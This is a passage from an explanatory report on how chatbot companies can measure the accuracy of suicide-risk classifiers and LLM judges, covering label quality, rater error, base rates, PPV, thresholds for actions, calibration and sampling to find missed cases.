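In *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) tested such labels against real diagnoses. They trained three schizophrenia classifiers on Twitter data, each with a different proxy label, and a fourth on the posts of diagnosed patients. They tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 healthy people whose diagnoses clinicians had checked.

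| Who counted as a case in training | AUC with the same kind of label | AUC on patients |
|---|---|---|
| followers of a schizophrenia support group | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| people who wrote that they had a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| people whose statement clinicians judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier with the best score on its own kind of label did worst on patients. Its AUC of 0.20 is worse than guessing, because it mostly ranked healthy people above patients. It flagged two of the 20 patients and five of the nine healthy people.

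The followers of a support group include carers, professionals and campaigners. The classifier had learned to recognise people who talk about mental health. One healthy person was flagged after joking about using their phone in day mode "because I am mentally ill". Even the classifier built from clinician-checked statements missed one patient, who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

The test was small, and bad labels may not explain the whole drop. The proxy labels came from Twitter, but 99% of the patients' and healthy people's posts came from Facebook, which gave the patient-trained classifier an advantage. Still, the study shows why testing on held-back data isn't enough. If the held-back examples have the same faulty labels as the training examples, a classifier scores higher by repeating the errors in those labels.

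A chatbot company could make the same mistake with its own data, for example by labeling users as cases if they clicked on a crisis banner. The classifier would then learn to find people who click on banners, and someone in danger who closed the banner would count as a non-case.

### Checking an LLM judge

Companies can label far more conversations with an LLM judge than with clinicians, but they need to check the judge's labels against human ones. The usual method is to have people label a sample without seeing the judge's answers and then compare the two sets of labels.

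The VERA-MH study did this with four language models as judges. GPT-4o, the one it used for its main results, reached an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' majority rating, slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another. But a majority rating is less erratic than any one person's and so easier to agree with, which means the higher alpha doesn't make GPT-4o better than a clinician. When the study counted it as one more rater, alpha was 0.76. The judges were also less reliable on the rating that matters most, catching only 77% to 85% of the behaviour that the clinicians considered potentially harmful, depending on the model.

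Many studies check their judge less thoroughly. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to code more than 41,000 chatbot replies in simulated conversations about suicide. One researcher independently coded 100 of the replies and agreed with the model on 91% of judgments, with kappas between 0.68 and 0.88. The team had dropped any question with a kappa of 0.60 or less, so the range is little evidence of how the judge did on the harder questions. With only one human rater, the study also couldn't estimate how often two people would have disagreed.

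Getting the same answer every time is weaker evidence still. Lyu and colleagues used a version of Meta's Llama as a judge, and its verdicts were identical in three runs. But it marked a crisis resource as missing from 55 of the 65 replies that contained one. When they asked the same model only whether a resource was present, its answer was yes for 54 of those 55. The judge was repeating a mistake in how it applied the rule, and more runs would not have revealed it.

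### Shared blind spots

A company can use an LLM judge to look for cases its classifier missed. This works only if the judge recognises cases that the classifier doesn't. Suppose a classifier finds 80 of 100 true cases, and a judge finds 90 of them and raises no false alarms. If their misses are unrelated, the judge will find 72 of the cases the classifier flagged and 18 of those it missed, so the company will calculate a sensitivity of 72 out of 90, which is the correct 80%. If the judge's 10 misses are all cases the classifier missed too, the company will get 80 out of 90, or 89%. With a judge that missed the same 20 cases as the classifier, the company would get 100%.

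Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language-model judges that choose the better of two answers. The errors of ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21. A group of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r is worth n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent judges, so these ten are worth about 3.5.

More accurate models did not make more independent judgments. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. Mixing strong models with small open-weight ones gave more independent evidence, though the small models were much less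 accurate. The study did not test judgments of suicide risk, so the exact figures may not apply there.

Using a different kind of automated judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind and found that the two agreed with each other more than with human labels.

Shared errors are especially likely if the classifier and the judge come from the same model family, as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns. They are also likely if the company trained its classifier on the judge's labels, a cheap way to get training data. In that case, checking the classifier with the same judge mostly measures how well it reproduces the judge's labels.

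Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with trusted labels to find the mistakes the judges share. For risk classifiers, that set has to include indirect and coded language. Otherwise it will only show that the judge and the classifier both do well on plain statements, which was already fairly clear.

### When the raters are wrong

Errors in the labels can make a good classifier look poor. Suppose a clinician reviews 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are true cases, and correctly labels 90% of the true cases and 99% of the non-cases. The clinician marks 189 conversations as cases, made up of 90 true cases and 99 of the 9,900 non-cases. A perfect classifier flags only the 100 true cases, and 90 of those are among the 189. Measured against the clinician's labels, its sensitivity is therefore 90 / 189, or 48%.

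Most of the distortion comes from the 1% of non-cases that the clinician wrongly labels as cases, because non-cases are so common. If the clinician had labeled every non-case correctly, the perfect classifier would have had an apparent sensitivity of 100%.

If the classifier is imperfect, the result also depends on whether its errors coincide with the clinician's. The standard calculation assumes *conditional independence*, which means that the classifier is no more likely to miss a true case if the clinician missed it, and no more likely to flag a non-case if the clinician wrongly labelled it. The table shows the results for the invented classifier from the error table, which has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, first with this assumption and then without it.

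| Classifier | True sensitivity | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 48% |
| Invented classifier, errors unrelated to the clinician's | 80% | 39% |
| Invented classifier, errors overlapping as much as possible | 80% | 95% |
| Exact copy of the clinician | 90% | 100% |

The copy scores 52 points higher than the perfect classifier, although it misses 10 people and raises 99 false alarms. The assumption that the classifier's errors are independent of the clinicians' is also least plausible where companies are most likely to rely on it, because a classifier trained on clinicians' labels will tend to misread the same jokes and overlook the same hints as the clinicians who test it.

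If the clinician's own error rates are known, a formula can undo the distortion:

true sensitivity = (flagged × rater specificity − flagged but not labelled) / (labelled − total × (1 − rater specificity))

For the perfect classifier, this gives (100 × 0.99 − 10) / (189 − 10,000 × 0.01) = 89 / 89, or 100%. But assuming the clinician's specificity was 99.5% would give 64%, and assuming it was 98.5% would give 227%. Companies are unlikely to know their raters' specificity to within half a percentage point.

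*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested this formula on simulated data. It worked well when errors were independent and the condition was fairly common, but it failed when errors were correlated. At base rates of 1% and 2%, the average estimate of sensitivity was in the trillions. The formula is useful for checking how much a result depends on the raters, but it can't replace better labels at a chatbot's base rates.

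### Getting better labels

A second clinician can remove most of the false labels by reading only the conversations that the first one labelled as cases. In the example, that is 189 extra readings instead of 10,000. If the second clinician is equally skilled and the two clinicians' errors are unrelated, 81 true cases and one non-case stay labelled as cases, and the perfect classifier's apparent sensitivity rises from 48% to 99%. However, 19 true cases are now unlabelled, so 19 of the perfect classifier's 100 flags would look like false alarms.

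A majority vote of three such clinicians on every conversation would avoid most of that loss. It would leave about 97 true cases and 3 non-cases, but would require 30,000 readings. Both calculations assume that the clinicians' errors are unrelated. When raters hold different standards, as Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists did, a vote only records which standard more of the panel holds.

Many teams settle disagreements by adjudication, in which the raters discuss a case or a designated person decides. Who decides can change the result. Lyu and colleagues settled 52 of their 94 items by deferring to one rater under a rule agreed in advance. When they used the other rater's labels instead, an LLM judge's miss rate for crisis resources changed by 9.8 percentage points, though none of the study's conclusions changed direction. A company can run the same check by publishing its results under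 each rater's labels as well as the final labels.

Sending back only the conversations on which the classifier and the clinicians disagree gives biased results, and researchers generally advise against it (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*). A second review can either confirm the clinicians' label, which leaves the classifier's score unchanged, or change it to match the classifier's, which raises the score. Nobody re-examines the conversations that both got wrong. Adding a random sample of agreed cases may reduce the bias, but the review found that researchers still need to establish whether it is enough.

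Graded labels preserve information that a yes or no loses. Krishnan and colleagues use four levels: a mention of suicide with no sign of personal risk, passive thoughts or serious distress, active thoughts with signs such as a method, and an attempt or immediate danger. Each level corresponds to a different response, from making resources available to emergency care. With such labels, a company can report whether its misses are mostly borderline cases or include people with a plan. It can also record how many raters chose each level instead of a single answer. But raters find it harder to agree on grades than on a yes or no, so each level needs enough examples to measure agreement, and a sample of 20 posts is too small for that.

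Latent-class models need no trusted standard at all. They treat the true state as unknown and use the pattern of agreement among several imperfect tests to estimate the base rate and the accuracy of every test at once. Three yes-or-no tests have eight possible combinations of answers. Because the shares of these combinations add up to 100%, only seven are independent, which is just enough to estimate seven unknowns: the base rate and the sensitivity and specificity of each test.

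Medical researchers use these models when no perfect test exists. In *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) applied them to five tests for the gut infection campylobacter in 623 patients, because the usual laboratory culture misses some infections. They caution that the models usually assume the tests' errors are independent and can perform poorly when some combinations of results are rare. Some models allow for related errors, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report in their 2019 review that different versions can fit the same data well and still give different estimates of accuracy.

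A chatbot company could try this with its classifier, an LLM judge and a clinician's reading, but all three work from the same text, so their errors are likely to be related. If an unwell user reveals nothing, all three will agree that the user is well, and their agreement will raise the model's estimate of their accuracy. Replacing one of them with the user's answers in an interview would add information from outside the text, but a transcript shows what a user expressed, while interview answers describe what the user feels. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* notes that latent-class models assume every test measures the same underlying state.

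To make a claim about people, a company therefore has to interview at least some users and report separately how their answers compare with the labels. If clinicians label 50 users' conversations as safe and 10 of those users report suicidal thoughts when asked, the company has learned of a risk it could not have found by having more people read the conversations.

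## What rarity does to the meaning of a flag

Better labels don't change how rare the true cases are. On a general chatbot, nearly everyone the classifier screens is in no danger, so even a tiny error rate among them can produce more false flags than there are people at risk.

### From base rate to PPV

A flagged user is either a true case that the classifier caught or a non-case that it wrongly flagged. Bayes' rule therefore gives PPV in terms of the base rate, in the form that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* uses for medical tests:

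PPV = sensitivity × base rate / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

At OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.15%, one million weekly users would include 1,500 true cases and 998,500 non-cases. The error rates below are invented.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 1,425 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 100% | 99% | 1,500 | 9,985 | 13% |
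| 95% | 99.9% | 1,425 | 999 | 59% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 750 | 999 | 43% |

Catching every case barely changes the PPV, while cutting false alarms by nine-tenths raises it from 12% to 59%. PPV alone is not enough to judge a classifier, since the one in the last row misses half the people in danger and still has a far higher PPV than the one in the first row.

Real software shows the same pattern. Nelson and colleagues used error rates from their simulated messages to project each filter's PPV if 2% of messages were true cases. OpenAI's moderation software would have a PPV of 90%, but it missed 58% of the crises. The Verily filter would have a PPV of 72% and missed 1% of them. A filter made by Nvidia, with a sensitivity and a specificity of about 76% each, would have a PPV of 6%.

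Doctors often do this calculation with the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Multiplying the odds before a test by this ratio gives the odds after a positive result. Spittal and colleagues cite 10 as the minimum for a clinically meaningful test. At a base rate of 0.15%, the odds that a user is a true case start at 1 to 666, and a ratio of 10 raises them only to about 1 to 67, which is a PPV of 1.5%. For half of all flags to be right, the ratio must be 666. With 95% sensitivity, that requires a specificity of 99.86%.

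Small test sets can't establish a specificity that high. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless conversations, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is still about 0.1%. In the study by Nelson and colleagues, OpenAI's software raised one false alarm on 900 messages, and the lower confidence limit for its specificity was 99.4%. At a base rate of 0.15%, the measured specificity would give a PPV of 36%, but the lower limit would give less than 10%.

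A company could also quote its classifier's negative predictive value, the share of unflagged users who are not true cases. This is 99.99% for the classifier in the first row, but software that never flagged anyone would get 99.85%.

### Services where more users are at risk

People who use a mental-health app are more likely to be in danger than people who want help with a spreadsheet. In the Ash audit, clinicians found suicidal ideation or self-injury in 1% of 600 random conversations. Counts in *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults*, a study of the German counselling chat krisenchat, imply that about one in five users had suicidal thoughts. With the same invented sensitivity of 95%, the PPV would be:

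| Base rate | PPV at 99% specificity | PPV at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (general chatbot) | 12% | 59% |
| 1% (mental-health app) | 49% | 91% |
| 20% (crisis chat) | 96% | 99.6% |

A company that sells one classifier to all three services could truthfully advertise a PPV of 96% from the crisis chat, even though seven in eight flags on the general chatbot would be wrong.

The 1% base rate in the middle row is based on only six conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%. At 99% specificity, that range would put the PPV between roughly 26% and 68%.

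Specificity may also be lower where the base rate is higher. Most users of a crisis chat who aren't suicidal are still distressed, and their messages are easier to mistake for true cases than questions about spreadsheets are. If specificity dropped to 90% there, the PPV would be 70% instead of 96%.

### A published prevalence is a classifier's output

The 0.15% that OpenAI published may simply be the share of users that its software flagged. Such a share mixes true cases with false alarms:

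flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. The true share of cases among users is then (0.0015 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.06%. Of the 1,500 users flagged in every million, about 1,000 are false alarms and 500 are true cases, and the classifier misses another 56. With this lower base rate, the PPVs in the first table would fall from 12% to 5% and from 59% to 35%.

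The flagged share matches the true share when misses and false alarms are equal in number, which for this classifier occurs at a base rate of about 1%. It is too high at lower base rates, where false alarms outnumber misses, and too low at higher ones, as in a crisis chat. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same for other rare kinds of content, where the false-alarm rate accounts for most of the error.

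The flagged share can also change when the share of suicidal users doesn't. If a new version of this classifier had a specificity of 99.95%, the flagged share would fall from 0.15% to 0.10%, and a company could mistakenly report that a third fewer of its users were suicidal.

With a specificity of 99.8%, the formula gives a negative share of suicidal users, because false alarms alone would exceed OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such an impossible result rules out the assumed error rates. So if OpenAI's figure is a raw share of flagged users, the specificity must be at least 99.85%.

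The harder problem is knowing the error rates precisely enough. In one HIV survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive. Edwards and colleagues correct this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. About four-fifths of the estimate's variance comes from uncertainty about the test's specificity, which an earlier study had estimated from only 32 women without HIV.

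A chatbot company would need a far larger sample. Even if it checked 100,000 non-cases and measured a specificity of 99.9%, it could only place the true share between about 0.03% and 0.08%. It would take much less work to read flagged conversations, measure the PPV directly and use the simpler correction from earlier (flagged share × PPV / sensitivity). If the company already knew its sensitivity, reading 400 random flags and finding a third of them correct would narrow the range to between 0.05% and 0.06%.

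The correction works for an LLM judge too, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, with error rates from a set of examples that people have labelled. It has limits:

- If sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the formula divides by a number near zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result then becomes unstable.
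- No correction can recover cases from a judge that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction software that caught about a fifth of the failure patterns and flagged none at all in one batch that did contain failures.
- The error rates and the flagged share must use the same unit of analysis. A company can't correct a share of weekly users with a sensitivity measured on single messages.

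### Choosing a threshold for each action

Whether a PPV is high enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if the chance that it is right, multiplied by the benefit to a true case, exceeds the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm to a non-case. This sets a minimum chance for acting. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. Her minimum is 10%, which means she considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

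With that minimum, written p, a company can put true and false flags on one scale:

net benefit = true flags − false flags × p / (1 − p)

The invented classifier from the error table had three possible thresholds. In 10,000 conversations with 100 true cases, it raised 95 true flags and 990 false flags at a threshold of 0.3, 80 true and 198 false at 0.5, and 50 true and 20 false at 0.8. The minimum chances below are also invented. They are value judgements, so test data cannot supply them.

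| Action | Minimum chance | Net benefit at 0.3 | at 0.5 | at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 1% | **85** | 78 | 50 |
| Review by staff | 5% | 43 | **70** | 49 |
| Message to a parent | 20% | −153 | 31 | **45** |
| Call to the police | 80% | −3,865 | −712 | −30 |

Each action has a different best threshold, but calling the police does more harm than good at all three thresholds, even though 71% of flags at 0.8 are correct. A mistaken flag can send police to the home of someone who was drafting a short story.

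Someone who thinks that one saved life outweighs many unneeded visits would set the minimum for calling the police well below 80%. But most people with suicidal thoughts are in no immediate danger, so a flag can correctly identify suicidal ideation without justifying a police visit. If 5 of the 50 true cases flagged at 0.8 were in immediate danger, the PPV for that purpose would be 5 out of 70, or 7%. A company that calls the police therefore needs a separate test in which the risk state is immediate danger, because the PPV of its banner is almost no evidence of how well its flags identify that danger.

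A threshold also doesn't transfer between services. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but the base rate is 0.15% instead of 1%, the best of the three thresholds rises from 0.3 to 0.5 for the banner and from 0.5 to 0.8 for staff review.

Decision-curve analysis repeats the net-benefit calculation over a range of minimum chances for acting and plots the results next to two simple policies, acting on everyone and acting on no one. It helps when people disagree about how bad a false alarm is, because the same classifier may have the highest net benefit under all their views. Suicide prediction researchers rarely use it. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and found decision curves for seven, from two studies. The researchers in both studies used the curve to pick a threshold, but they should have chosen a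 reasonable range beforehand by weighing the harms.

The minimum chance also depends on how well the action works. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, only patients with at least a 10% risk of heart attack should take it, but if it prevents a fifth, the minimum falls to 5%. By the same logic, no PPV would justify showing a helpline banner that helped nobody.

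### When a score is a probability

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores are true probabilities, so that one in five users with a score of 0.2 is a true case. With such a classifier, a company that wanted at least a 20% chance of a true case before alerting a parent could set its threshold at 0.2.

The invented classifier isn't. Subtracting the counts at one threshold from those at the next shows how often each range of scores is right:

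| Score | Flags | True cases | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 807 | 15 | 2% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 208 | 30 | 14% |
| above 0.8 | 70 | 50 | 71% |

These bands also show why an overall PPV can mislead. At a threshold of 0.5, the PPV is 29%, above the 20% minimum for messaging a parent. But that figure combines 70 strong flags with 208 weak ones that are right only 14% of the time, so messaging parents about those 208 users would do more harm than good.

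A good AUC doesn't show that the predicted risks are accurate, because it depends only on how the scores rank users. Dividing every score by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, as Vickers and colleagues point out, but a patient with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4%.

Training data can instead inflate the scores. Developers often train on a set where half the examples are true cases, so that the software has enough of them to learn from. If a classifier perfectly calibrated on such a set gives a message a score of 95%, and the base rate in use is 0.15% with otherwise similar messages, the message has only about a 3% chance of being a true case. Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate in use, but they seldom do. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that 41 of the 167 models were developed on data altered to make suicide or self-harm look more common, and that developers corrected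 only one of the 41 for this. The original studies checked calibration for only 15 models.

Calibration can also fail for the highest scores, where a company would take its most drastic actions. Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe two models for predicting suicide deaths that performed fairly well on new data overall, but overestimated the risk two- to fourfold for patients in the top 0.5% of scores.

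### How accurate suicide prediction has to be

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) worked out how accurate predictions of suicide attempts must be to be worth paying for. They simulated American adults who see a family doctor. In the simulation, software flagged some patients, a doctor assessed each one flagged, and the patient was offered one of two programmes. They counted a programme as worthwhile if it cost no more than $150,000 per year of healthy life gained.

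| | Follow-up calls | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Annual health care cost per patient | $96 | $1,088 |
| Assumed reduction in suicide attempts | 17% | 53% |
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| PPV needed for suicide attempts | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed for suicide deaths | 0.07% | 0.2% |

A PPV of 0.8% means that 124 of 125 flagged patients would not have attempted suicide that year. About 740 patients would have to receive the calls to prevent one attempt. Ross and colleagues argue that this is normal in preventive medicine, because US guidelines recommend blood thinners for some heart patients whose yearly stroke risk is between 0.6% and 2%. Several existing models were accurate enough by this standard.

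The PPV needed depends on how well the programme works. If the calls were half as effective, it would double to 1.6%. The estimates of effectiveness are the weakest part of the study, since most of the evidence on both programmes comes from people who sought help at an emergency department, often after an attempt. Patients picked out by software may respond differently. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend pilot projects and consider large-scale use premature.

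The benefit is also modest. At a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 95%, the follow-up calls would lower the suicide rate from 15.3 to 14.8 per 100,000 people a year.

A chatbot company can't adopt 0.8% as its own target, because that figure is for suicide attempts over the following year, and a chatbot's classifier usually detects current suicidal thoughts. The calculation also assumes an assessment by a doctor and repeated phone calls, which a banner doesn't provide. The company can still use the same method, which is to name the action, estimate what it achieves and costs, and calculate the PPV it needs.

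### Does a low PPV make detection useless?

Spittal and colleagues reject suicide prediction as too inaccurate. They calculate that its positive predictive value (PPV) becomes clinically useful only when the likelihood ratio is at least 50 and the base rate is at least 6.5%, or when the ratio is at least 20 and the base rate is at least 16%. They object to Ross and colleagues' result because, at a sensitivity of 17% or 36%, most of the people who will attempt suicide would not get the programme.

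In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue against earlier critics that nobody can call a PPV too low without knowing what happens after a flag. They say a low PPV may not be a problem if being flagged does no harm and the response has other benefits. (Fazel helped develop two of the models such critics target.) They agree that false alarms can wear clinicians out, and they know of no trial that has tested whether using any suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

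Seyedsalehi and Fazel have the better argument about PPV. When PPV is 12%, most flags are wrong, but a flagged user is still 83 times as likely as the average user to be a true case. A reviewer would need to read about eight flagged conversations to find one true case, compared with 667 chosen at random.

A second check can reach a much higher PPV than the first because it starts from a base rate of 12%. Suppose reviewers read all 11,410 flags from the first example, recognise 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirm 1% of the false ones. They would confirm about 1,283 true cases and 100 false alarms, a PPV of 93%. This optimistically assumes that reviewers don't tend to misjudge the same messages as the classifier. Review is also expensive. At five minutes per flag, it would take about 24 full-time staff for every million users, or five if the classifier's specificity were 99.9%.

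Without reviewers, a company has to rely on the action being harmless and placing little burden on users. Nelson and colleagues call for human checks partly because false alarms burden users who aren't in crisis. That reason is convincing for messages to parents but less so for a banner, unless the banner does measurable harm, which a later section considers.

Even small harms add up over time. With a weekly specificity of 99%, 41% of users who are never in danger would get at least one false flag within a year if each week's errors were independent. In reality, the same people, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses or a teenager who jokes about dying, would probably trigger the classifier repeatedly. Fewer users would then see an unneeded banner, but some would see it often. A company should therefore report false flags per user per year as well as per week.

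Low-burden actions also don't help the people a classifier misses. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a model that flagged the top 1% of visits to mental-health clinics had a PPV of 11% for suicide attempts within 90 days, but a sensitivity of only 18%.

Spittal and colleagues want hospitals to help every patient who has self-harmed, without first trying to predict who is at risk. No company could phone every user of a general chatbot, but it could show all of them a small permanent link to a helpline. The link would reach the users the classifier misses. A company that defends its classifier's banner as cheap and harmless should therefore show that the banner does more good than the link would.

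## How to measure the cases a classifier misses

A permanent link would reach users whom the classifier misses, but a company can't know how many there are without looking for them. Staff read flagged conversations because they have to decide what to do about each one, and hardly anyone reads the rest. In the example below, a reader finds one true case in every two flagged conversations, but only one in 2,500 unflagged ones.

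### Verification bias

Suppose a company's reviewers confirm 900 flags in a year, and the company learns of five missed cases through complaints. It could divide 900 by 905 and report a sensitivity of 99%. But nobody looked for other misses, so the true figure might be 50%. This distortion is called *verification bias*, and it arises when people check mainly the flagged cases against the reference standard.

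*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example of 500 imaginary patients who have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling up the biopsy results to all 500 patients gives about 67 cancers among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

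Verification bias is common in medicine. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

Checking flagged and unflagged conversations by different methods also biases estimates of the classifier's accuracy. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, sensitivity and specificity both come out too high when researchers use a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones. A chatbot company would make this mistake if clinicians read its flagged conversations while an LLM judge scanned the others.

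### Sampling both groups

The remedy is to read some conversations from each group and weight the results by the size of the group. Lawyers face the same task when they need to know whether a search of millions of documents has found the relevant ones, and Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, sets out the statistics for them. For a risk classifier, the steps are:

1. List all conversations from a chosen period and note which ones the classifier flagged at the threshold in use.
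2. Draw one random sample from the flagged conversations and another from the unflagged ones.
3. Mix the two samples, hide the flags, and have clinicians label every conversation.
4. Multiply the share of true cases in each sample by the size of the group it came from.

Here is an invented example with one million conversations:

| | Conversations | Read by clinicians | True cases found | Estimated true cases in the group |
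|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 500 | 250 (50%) | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 5,000 | 2 (0.04%) | 396 |

The estimated sensitivity is 5,000 / (5,000 + 396), or about 93%. A company that skipped the last step would divide 250 by 252 and get 99%.

Hiding the flags matters because a clinician who knows that the software flagged nothing may read less carefully. Hiding them can be difficult, though. When Ash's classifier confirms a risk, the chatbot goes into a stricter mode for up to five turns, and an attentive reader might notice the change in its replies.

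The sample of unflagged conversations has to be random, because the correction assumes that only the flag affects which conversations the clinicians read. If the company adds conversations that users complained about, it will overestimate how many cases the classifier misses. It will underestimate that number if users in distress are less likely to consent to having their chats read.

A second clinician has to confirm each apparent miss. If the first clinician wrongly labelled 1% of non-cases as cases, they would add about 50 false misses to the two real ones among the 5,000 unflagged conversations, and the estimated sensitivity would drop to about a third.

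### How far two misses can move the estimate

The 93% sensitivity estimate depends almost entirely on the two misses the clinicians found. If they had found one, the estimate would have been 96%, and if they had found four, it would have been 86%. Two misses in 5,000 conversations are compatible with a true rate of about 0.005% to 0.14%, or between 48 and 1,430 misses among all the unflagged conversations. The 95% interval for sensitivity therefore runs from roughly 78% to 99%.

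By comparison, the uncertainty about the flagged group hardly matters. Finding 250 true cases in 500 leaves a margin of about 4.5 percentage points either way, but that moves the estimated sensitivity by less than one point. The company should spend its clinicians' time on unflagged conversations:

| Unflagged conversations read | Misses found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 78% to 99% |
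| 20,000 | 8 | 87% to 97% |
| 50,000 | 20 | 89% to 95% |

Published medical studies have reported estimates more fragile than this one. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a human papillomavirus test in which 122 of the 435 participants had the reference examination. The study reported a sensitivity of 100% after correcting for verification bias, but gave no confidence interval. The researchers had found no missed cases, and finding one would have lowered the estimate to 70%.

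Small samples also tend to overstate the software's sensitivity. Webber gives the example of a search that returned 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents, a true sensitivity of 25%. If reviewers read 100 of the documents the search returned and 100 of those it didn't, the average estimate is 31%. About one time in 20, they find no missed documents, and the estimate is 100%. Webber warns that people who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to read less, because a smaller sample is less likely to include a miss. Reporting a confidence interval removes that incentive, because the interval gets wider as the sample shrinks.

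### The rule of three

A classifier can miss cases even if a sample contains no misses. If the true rate of an event is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. So after n tries without an event, the 95% upper limit for its rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show a sensitivity of at least 95%, a company has to show that its classifier misses at most 5% of true cases. Setting 3/n equal to 5% gives n = 60, so the classifier has to catch 60 true cases out of 60. The company has to find those 60 cases without using the classifier, because the classifier has by definition caught every case it flagged. The simplest way is to read random conversations. At OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.15%, finding 60 true cases takes about 40,000 conversations.

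If the classifier misses one or two, the company needs a larger sample to support the same claim:

| | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases needed | 60 | 93 | 124 |
| Conversations at a base rate of 0.15% | 40,000 | 62,000 | 83,000 |
| Conversations at 1% | 6,000 | 9,300 | 12,400 |
| Conversations at 20% | 300 | 465 | 620 |

(These are one-sided limits. A two-sided 95% interval starting at 95% would require 72 true cases with no miss.)

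Sampling the flagged conversations separately doesn't reduce the number of conversations the company has to read. In the example with one million conversations, the base rate is about 0.54%, so the company would need to read about 11,000 random conversations. If it already knew how many flags were correct, it would still need to read about 11,000 unflagged conversations and find no misses.

The classifier also needs a true sensitivity well above 95% to have a good chance of passing. Even at 99%, it would catch all 60 cases only 55% of the time. A company should therefore plan for a sample large enough that the classifier can miss a few cases and still pass.

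One clinician would need about two years to review 40,000 conversations at five minutes each. That is a small expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users. A start-up would find it expensive, but one that runs a mental-health app needs far fewer conversations because its base rate is higher.

### Reading fewer conversations

Social media companies have a similar problem, because the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation without defining the word. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that companies should report PPV and sensitivity. They built a simple keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only 33% of toxic comments.

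They also calculated how many random texts people must label to estimate the share of violations to within a fifth of its true value. If the share is 1%, people must label about 9,500 texts, and if it is 0.1%, about 96,000. By the same formula, the 0.04% share in the invented example would require about 240,000.

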